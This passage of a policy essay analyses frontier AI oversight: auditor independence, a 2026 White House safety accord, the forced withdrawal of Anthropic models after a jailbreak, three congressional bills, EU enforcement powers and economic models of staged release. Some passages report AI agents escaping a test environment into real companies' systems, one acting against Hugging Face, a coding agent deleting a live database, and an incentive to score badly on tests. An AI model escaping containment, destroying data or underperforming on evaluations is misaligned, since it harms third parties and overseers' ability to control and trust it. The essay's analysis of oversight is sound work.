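The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, a moderate effect, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory and tended to save severe penalties for extreme cases. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

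The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the treated factories got nearly all of them at once. A government that copied only the random assignment might get weaker results. The experiment also doesn't show that more inspection always helps. In a companion experiment, Duflo and her co-authors doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories in Gujarat, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra random inspections were less effective at finding the worst offenders than inspections that officials targeted themselves.

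Frontier AI is harder to test than Gujarat's factories in two ways. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them already work for developers, so there would be few testers to choose from at random. A second tester may also get a different result even if the first was honest, because a model's performance depends on the tester's software and computing budget. But a second tester can examine an identical copy of the model, while a factory may have changed its fuel since the auditor's visit. If the first tester has to save the model version, the questions and the settings, repeating a sample of the tests should be fairly cheap.

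### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to that summer's AI incidents.

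*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should have if they train and deploy frontier models. The companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including whether the models hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

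The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

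In early December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The list names SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
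| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

Outsiders will be able to see whether some of these things have happened, which improves on a pledge without dates, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. In that month, a company might well ask the auditor to help write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about the conflict of interest when a firm judges controls it helped to design.

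Desai identifies real gaps in the accord, though her company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give a team of experts several months with its internal models, another could pay a consultancy to read its policies, and both could say they had kept the commitment.

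The accord is closest to the design in which developers hire their own auditors. Developers set the standards, choose the tester and can decline to renew the contract. Gujarat's factories were in the same position under the old system, except that the state required them to commission an audit and could penalise them for what the audit found.

Financial auditors also work for the companies they check, and Congress has made that arrangement safer. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress gave the power to hire and dismiss auditors to a committee of independent directors, banned auditors from selling most other services to the same client, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The accord's board committee resembles the committee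 of independent directors, although its stated role is to receive the auditor's reports rather than to choose the auditor. The accord has no similar ban on selling other services and no board to inspect auditors' work.

The six companies could fix much of this without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let someone outside the industry assign auditors from a list of qualified firms, excluding any with a conflict of interest. They could ask the American or British testing institute to repeat a sample of the tests. Each auditor could publish what it examined, what the company would not let it examine and which findings the company disputed. An auditor's main risk at present is losing the client, but under these arrangements it would risk its reputation if it missed something obvious.

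A voluntary scheme like this would also give legislators something to copy, and the accord acknowledges that its measures may one day become law. The scheme would still leave open what happens when an auditor reports a serious danger and the company's directors disagree. Under the accord, the directors decide, and no outsider can force the company to withhold the model.

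## Powers to restrict a model, and limits on those powers

If an auditor reports a serious danger and the company's directors want to release the model anyway, only a public authority can overrule them. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to switch off two models under a law written for other purposes. Congress is now considering three bills that would create a specific power to block models, and the European Commission has had one since August. Officials can also do harm by using such a power carelessly or against a company they dislike, so it is very important what they have to prove and to whom.

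### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. At the base, officials try to persuade a firm to correct a problem. If the firm refuses, they move up to a warning letter, then a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. They return to milder measures when the firm cooperates. Most cases end near the base because firms know that harsher sanctions can follow.

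A regulator can credibly threaten a ban only if it also has intermediate powers. One that can only advise or ban will often do nothing about a moderate problem, because a ban would hurt customers, provoke a lawsuit and look excessive. Firms can predict this and ignore the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration was in this position with the painkiller Vioxx. By 2000 a trial had found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among people taking an older drug. The agency wanted a stronger warning on the label but had no power to order one, and taking the drug off the market seemed out of proportion to the evidence at the time. It negotiated with Merck for more than a year, and the new label appeared in April 2002. In 2007 Congress gave the agency one of the intermediate powers it had lacked, the power to order label changes.

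For a frontier model, the middle steps might include an order to strengthen a safeguard by a certain date and a fine for missing the deadline. Officials could also limit the model to vetted customers, or have the developer switch off only one ability, such as hacking.

The pyramid assumes that a regulator has time to escalate if its first request is refused. A factory that ignores a letter pollutes for a few more weeks. But if a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon, officials who start with a letter may be too late to stop the release. An overseer of frontier AI therefore needs an emergency power to go straight to suspension. It also needs the middle steps, because officials who have only an emergency power will be tempted to describe ordinary problems as emergencies.

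### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on its first day and spent the following year dismantling other federal AI safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Then in April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* recounts. By May the White House was negotiating with the leading developers, who cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures and partly to get the new tools to the people who defend computer networks.

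President Trump signed the resulting executive order on 2 June. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models it would cover. It also gave them 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The agencies would help choose the "trusted partners" who received a model next. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) emphasises the NSA's role. The Commerce Department's testing centre had no role, and officials had told it to take down an announcement of its new testing agreements, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

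The order states that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security points out that the president could not have imposed one by order alone, because the courts would have blocked it immediately unless an existing statute or a new one from Congress authorized it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its statutory export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Under American export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The order therefore covered foreign users in California and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

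Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reconstructs the reasons for the order from company statements and an unnamed official who spoke to Axios. The administration had asked Anthropic to hold the models back, but Anthropic released them. Officials then learned, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak that they believed would let unapproved users reach Fable's hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic worked with the government on its security, and both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

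By then OpenAI had received similar treatment. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such vetting the long-term norm but considered it the best way to get wider access approved. It made the models generally available on 9 July.

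The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that several companies went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter in which 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked the president to release the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

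### The security case and its critics

The government's best argument is that waiting would have helped attackers. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. If a jailbreak gives the public a tool that finds thousands of such flaws, each day of access favours the attackers, and withdrawing the model later does not undo a break-in. Officials had tried persuasion first and had no gentler legal power to use, and Congress could not have passed a law in time. Officials also could not have explained themselves fully in public without describing a working jailbreak and their own unrepaired systems. Losing access to two new models for 19 days is a small harm compared with a serious attack on a hospital network or a power company.

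Many of the critics accept most of this. Transformer agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models but objects to how it did so. The decision was not based on a formal test or any agreed threshold. It stretched export law to a purpose Congress had not designed it for, and it came after release, when customers had already begun to depend on the models. The administration was also already in conflict with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to punish the company.

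The restriction on GPT-5.6 is some evidence against the second explanation. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) had described whether Anthropic was being singled out as the big open question, and the news about OpenAI largely answered it. But the news added weight to a warning from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. These may serve the public at first and later concern what a model is allowed to say. After 12 June every developer had a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, whatever it asked for.

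Ayres and Braithwaite's theory would have predicted OpenAI's response. The government had just used a sanction from the top of the pyramid on a competitor, so a request from the base was enough. But in their account, the firm knows which rule it has to obey. Even before the news about OpenAI, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the administration as shaping the industry case by case without spelling out rules. Without clear rules, a developer may hold back a safe model because it fears officials, or release a dangerous one because nobody has objected yet.

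Critics from different political camps describe the arrangement in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order in practice set up an involuntary preapproval system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". RANE, a risk consultancy, is more concerned about trade, and thinks limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad.

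Urgency excused improvisation in June, but not by August, when officials had spent two months on a framework and had shown a draft to the largest companies. The 28 organisations acknowledge that some of the framework may need to stay secret, and they asked only for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that showing these only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, who cannot prepare for a review without seeing its terms.

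### Three bills in Congress

OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI safety summit in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Enthusiasm for licensing then faded in Washington and returned with the incidents of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers, but would also override state AI laws. By early December three other bills were under discussion, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

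| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and stage | Rep. Lori Trahan; introduced in July, revised in November | Sen. Adam Schiff; announced on 3 December | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
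| Power to block | Emergency orders | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release; emergency orders |
| Pacing of capabilities | No direct provision | No direct provision | Limits on growth in capabilities or on what goes into development; required human oversight |

The bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. MONITOR bars a developer from releasing an advanced model until it has approval, so an overworked agency causes delay. FRONTIER lets a developer proceed unless the Commerce Secretary steps in, so an overworked agency may let a dangerous model through. Critics of licensing worry more about delay, and supporters worry more about dangerous releases. Both are less likely if the agency has enough staff, but the testing centre's current budget of $10 million to $15 million suggests that the agency would be understaffed.

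FRONTIER describes the emergency power in the most detail. In the July version, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer then gets an expedited hearing where the government must prove its case, a court can review the result, and the Secretary reports to Congress, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, is much the same as in the state laws, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

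That version also bases duties on developers' size. According to PolicyRisk, the revenue thresholds are $50 million for developers the bill covers and $5 billion for the very largest. Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire auditors every year to check that they follow it. According to BillTrack50's summary, the very largest would also undergo continuing assessment by licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the framework itself is good enough. Congress's audit office would report annually on whether these verifiers were independent of the industry. This is a sensible precaution, given how auditors in Gujarat behaved when factories hired them, but a yearly report would reveal a lack of independence without changing who pays the verifiers.

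The verifiers would find it difficult to apply the standard in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can always project enormous benefits, from new medicines to faster economic growth, and a verifier has little basis for disputing these projections. The Clean Air Act avoids this problem by requiring EPA to protect health first and consider costs later. The revised FRONTIER bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three.

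The Foundation for American Innovation was more favourable to the July version, calling it unusually promising. It liked that one federal framework would replace new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while states kept authority over how people use AI. Trahan's revision dropped this arrangement. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, is not formally sponsoring the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. A developer that preferred one national rule to several state ones now has less reason to support the bill.

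Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators inside each company would test models before internal use as well as before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a check before release alone could have come too late. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as one did against Hugging Face. The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These would give the regulator an option between a warning and a ban.

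The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) partly supports the choice of government evaluators over private ones. It says that a market of private assessors would have to start from nothing, whereas a government team might be faster and more independent with roughly five frontier developers to cover. It also warns that the strength of any such check is limited by the agency's capacity to keep up with releases.

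SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. The regulator could require developers to specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs, and to keep to them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to enforce than one on capabilities, which would depend on tests that saturate within a year or so and would give developers a reason to score badly.

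Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 129 days, it will grow about 19-fold in that time. The delay would also repeat the problem of June, because for a year and a half the government would have an emergency power but very few milder ones. Congress could reduce the gap by starting the simplest duties first. Developers already write safety frameworks and report some incidents under state law, so a federal duty to do both would need little preparation.

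### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out what a law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training as well as releases. When a developer produced a much stronger model, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

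The waiting period, the most original part, would let the public use a new model while stopping the developer from immediately using it for AI research, where mistakes could carry over into its successors. At the 129-day doubling rate, 60 to 90 days is about half to two-thirds of a doubling, so the delay would be noticeable but not a freeze. It would be hard to enforce because only someone inside the company could check which model the researchers were using, and someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger".

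Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge fits this plan rather poorly, although the suspicion is reasonable in general because large developers can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than start-ups can. If the law covers only the biggest developers, start-ups avoid that cost. The waiting period would most restrict whoever has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and would give competitors time to catch up.

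An earlier proposal from Anthropic is better evidence for Sacks's view. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the bill would have let evaluators certify themselves, so they could compete to offer the least bothersome audit. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could have tightened the rules. The draft also contained good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the section on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

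Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that wanted protection because the government had treated it capriciously. That motive is understandable after June, but it can lead a company to shape a law around its own grievance. Legislators can take Anthropic's advice on what is technically possible and get advice on the regulator's powers from someone else.

### The European Commission's powers

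Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It has a much fuller range of enforcement powers, from mild to severe, than American officials had in June.

| Step | European Commission since August 2026 | US federal government in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Structured dialogue with the developer | Voluntary tests, private requests to delay a release |
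| Evidence | Can demand documents and access to the model, including source code | Needed the developer's consent |
| Binding promise | Can make a developer's own commitments legally binding | No equivalent for AI safety |
| Order to reduce a risk | Can require safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern | No equivalent for AI safety |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for releasing an unsafe model |
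| Removal | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Export controls |

A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for breaking the main rules, refusing access or giving incorrect information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

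The Act's scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending it a qualified alert, which must state the facts and the panel's reasons for concern. Ignoring an alert that later proved correct would embarrass the Commission. The AI Office can respond to an alert by evaluating the model itself or appointing outside experts to do so. The Office can also demand information from a developer at the panel's request, so the panel can pursue a suspicion it cannot yet prove.

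The code of practice belongs near the base. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show compliance in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. This gives signatories a modest advantage and the Commission a detailed list of promises to check. CSIS sees signs of a consensus forming around having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and American state laws have moved in the same direction.

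The summer's agent incidents will probably be the first serious test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story Reuters carried, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month.

The companies have a plausible defence, since the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents entered the systems of real companies. However, OpenAI meant its test environment to be closed, and a court may hesitate to treat an escape as a real-world test. The Commission could also rely on the code, whose signatories agreed to manage risks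 throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the EU's graduated sanctions will not cover the stage at which the most alarming events of 2026 took place, and only the legislature can extend them to it.

These powers are also slow to use. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and can do so only for certain purposes, such as investigating a systemic risk or filling gaps in the information the developer provided. This process suits a dispute over inadequate documentation, but after a jailbreak like the one reported in June, the model might remain in public use for weeks before the Commission reached a decision, unless the developer agreed to withdraw it.

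### Limits on a body that acts fast

An overseer that can suspend a model within hours will sometimes be wrong, and the people harmed by its mistakes need protections that still let it act quickly. The government could have provided several of the usual protections in June with little difficulty.

With published criteria, Anthropic would have known before the release what could get Fable 5 blocked. A criterion might bar general release if testers can bypass a model's safeguards within a set number of hours and then use it to break into common software. Anthropic could then have searched for the jailbreak itself for the same number of hours. Officials can publish such a rule and still keep the test questions secret. Published criteria will never cover every danger, so the law also needs a general clause like FRONTIER's. The harm feared in the June order might have met FRONTIER's damage threshold,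 since the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost an estimated $10 billion. Officials would have found it harder to show that a catastrophe was imminent, but it would have been useful to make them answer that question in writing.

In June the public learned the government's reasons from Anthropic's statement and an unnamed official. A short written finding could have identified the danger, the evidence and what the developer had to change, with the jailbreak method in a classified annex. Other developers could then have checked their own models for the same weakness, including OpenAI, which was preparing GPT-5.6 at the time. Written reasons also make it harder for an administration to add conditions later that are unrelated to the danger, the abuse that the James Madison Institute fears. A law could also forbid such conditions.

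A time limit forces officials to re-examine the evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a company's shares for no more than ten business days. In the 1970s it kept one Canadian company's shares suspended for over a year by issuing a new order each time the old one expired, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not keep renewing the order on the same grounds. The June order ran for 19 days, a reasonable length, but the public account of it mentions no fixed end date, and the official's "few weeks" was only a prediction. A provisional order on a model might last 14 days and be renewable only if officials produced new evidence or persuaded a judge.

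Deadlines work differently in a routine review before release. If the developer may go ahead once the deadline passes, an understaffed agency that falls behind will let models out before it has finished reviewing them. The Institute for Security and Technology finds this weakness in a blueprint whose evaluator also has no power to block a release. If the developer has to wait indefinitely, the same agency can hold back a harmless model for months. One compromise is to let the model go to a limited group of customers, as GPT-5.6 did, if the deadline passes before the agency finishes. The agency would then have to justify any further delay.

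Proposals differ on whether the government must justify restricting a model before or after it acts. Anthropic's October draft would have required the Commerce Department to go to a federal court before blocking a model and make a detailed case of its own. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, the government acts first and defends its decision soon afterwards.

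American drug law has long allowed the government to act first and hold a hearing afterwards. The health secretary can suspend approval of a medicine at once if it poses an imminent hazard, but must offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. Secretaries have hardly ever used this power. The best-known case was in 1977, when the secretary suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug linked to deaths. Going to court first can also be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day on preliminary evidence. But a judge who had to settle every technical question about a frontier model from scratch would need far longer. For emergencies, FRONTIER's approach is safer, provided that the hearing takes place within days and the judge considers the harm on both sides.

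Anthropic had much less protection than either bill would give it. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, but it got its models back through negotiation. A company that can only negotiate has a strong incentive to offer whatever officials want. The Center for American Progress therefore asks for access to the courts, compulsory disclosure and a way for Congress to override a restriction.

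Protection from dismissal is the hardest limit to provide. The June decision came from officials whom the president can dismiss at will, and evaluations by the government's own testing centre had little influence on it. In October the president put AI policy under a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). According to Stan, this group negotiated the December deadlines for the companies that had signed the September accord, with the White House science adviser also present. All three bills would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

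Congress may not be able to change this for an agency's leaders. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president, and the Court has since let the president remove members of several boards that Congress meant to be independent. There is also a democratic argument for leaving the final decision to someone voters can hold responsible, since blocking a major model affects trade, defence and many jobs.

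The people who establish the facts are easier to protect. Congress could give the testing centre's scientists secure posts and require them to report on a model before the Secretary decides, or within days of an emergency order. The Secretary could reject their conclusion but would have to explain why to the developer, the relevant committees of Congress and a court. In June, this would have put on record whether the government's testers thought the jailbreak was as serious as Amazon's report apparently suggested. An administration that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had to get its scientists to agree or overrule them in writing.

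## When to restrict a technology whose harms are uncertain

Whoever can block an AI system must decide when to do so, usually before anyone knows how dangerous the system is. In the past few years, economists have begun to study this choice mathematically. Their models show that the right choice depends heavily on how an overseer learns about harm and whether people can undo a release that goes wrong. The models leave out most of politics and cannot provide the probability that a particular AI system will do harm.

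### A pilot worked through

Suppose a new technology is harmful with probability *p* and safe otherwise. If an overseer allows full release and the technology is safe, society gains 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, society loses 100 once and then withdraws it. On average, full release is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 20 − 120*p*.

The overseer could instead allow a pilot at one-tenth of the scale in the first period, which gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 10 if it is not. Assume for now that the pilot always reveals which is the case, and that full release follows only if the technology is safe. The pilot is then worth 11(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 11 − 21*p*, while a ban is worth zero.

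| Probability of harm | Full release | Reliable pilot | Pilot that misses half of harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 9.95 | 7.45 |
| 10% | 8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| 20% | −4 | 6.8 | −3.2 |
| 40% | −28 | 2.6 | −17.4 |
| 60% | −52 | −1.6 | −31.6 |

Full release is best when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. The reliable pilot is best from there up to about 52%, and a ban is best above that.

A developer would often choose differently. If it received all the gains but bore only a tenth of the losses, full release would be worth 20 − 30*p* to it and the pilot 11 − 12*p*, so it would prefer full release until *p* reached 50%. For values of *p* between 9% and 50%, the developer and society would disagree even if they agreed on the odds.

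The last column assumes that the pilot mistakes half of the harmful cases for safe ones. Each miss leads to full release and lowers the payoff by a further 100, so the pilot's expected payoff is only 11 − 71*p*. At a 20% probability of harm this is −3.2, which is worse than a ban and only slightly better than full release. This pilot is not the best choice at any value of *p*. With these payoffs, a pilot must catch more than 55% of harmful cases to be the best choice for some value of *p*.

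Much of the damage comes from overtrusting a clean result. If the probability of harm starts at 20%, a clean result from this pilot lowers it only to about 11%. Full release for the remaining period would then lose about 2 on average, so an overseer who knew how much the pilot missed would refuse. Suppose instead that the pilot were inconclusive half the time, but the overseer could tell when it was and allowed full release only after a definite finding of safety. At the same 20%, that pilot would be worth 2.8. The value of staged release therefore depends on the quality of its monitoring, and overseers need to know when a test could not have found a problem.

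### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The pilot reveals harm through use, but in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study what an overseer should do if it can learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the damage grows with its power. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

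A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain today exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*. Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *K* is the present value of what it would then lose. Because *μ* falls gradually, the least dangerous sectors should switch first and others should follow, slowly at first and then faster.

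In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

A technology that would bring faster growth should spread more slowly, but only if the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. For milder harms, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

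The long wait comes largely from the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. If the average were two years, the same formula would give full adoption in about 12 years at the lower growth rate. Better monitoring might shorten the wait in a similar way, although this calculation assumes that the disaster would happen sooner, as well as be discovered sooner.

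In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that people may discover a technology's harms only by using it. In this model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of potential use that takes place. If people can undo adoption, the need to learn becomes a reason to adopt faster. Someone may even accept an expected loss in the first period, because discovering a harm early lets everyone stop sooner. If people cannot undo adoption, an optimist should slow down, while a pessimist may still want a limited trial.

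A tenth-scale pilot in Gans's model would catch only a tenth of harmful cases, far too few to be useful with the payoffs above. The case for starting small therefore depends on whether a small trial reveals more than a proportional share of the danger. Testers can measure a frontier AI model's hacking ability in a laboratory, so there is little reason to let the public discover it. They would have found it harder to foresee a failure like the coding agent's deletion of a live database. This favors doing laboratory tests first and then using limited release to look for dangers those tests cannot reveal.

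### Limiting scale or charging for harm

Economists usually want firms to pay for the harm they do to others, through taxes or liability. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms would not bear themselves, would make firms adopt a new technology at the right time. A single rate for all sectors might not, because it could not change the order in which they adopt. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy, so the platform might adopt AI early when it should adopt it late. In such cases, a regulator could use what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the rest free.

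Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that making developers pay for harm works when developers and society honestly disagree about the risk. A developer who thinks a disaster is almost impossible will not worry about having to pay for one. An upfront tax could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less.

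If the risk is uncertain enough, the proposed policy has two stages. The regulator first limits the developer to a test on a set number of users, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. The right size for the test depends on the value of the information compared with the expected harm during the test. Developers would choose a larger test because they ignore most of that harm. In the model, this policy achieves the best possible result for society without the regulator having to find out what the developer believes.

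A regulator may also not know what the developer has learned. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that a developer learns privately as it scales up a technology, that the scaling is irreversible, and that the developer always wants to go further than the regulator would. They look for the policy that gives the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn and every way it might learn it. Under that policy, the developer pays a fixed entry fee and can then expand freely up to a hard limit. The limit could apply to the size of a model or to how widely people use it.

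Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra to expand, so it responds fully to what it discovers. If bad news makes the developer want to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer becomes confident enough to continue but society would still prefer to stop. In the worked example, a developer who put the probability of harm at 30% would expect to gain 11 from full release, while society would expect to lose 16. Without a hard limit, or a tax that rises steeply enough to act as one, society's worst-case losses can grow indefinitely as the technology expands.

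The drawback is that the limit also stops a developer who has good private reasons to be confident. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the regulator raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulates and lower it if the evidence gets worse. The limit should respond only to what the regulator has learned, so a regulator without testers of its own, or others it could trust, would have no sound basis for raising it.

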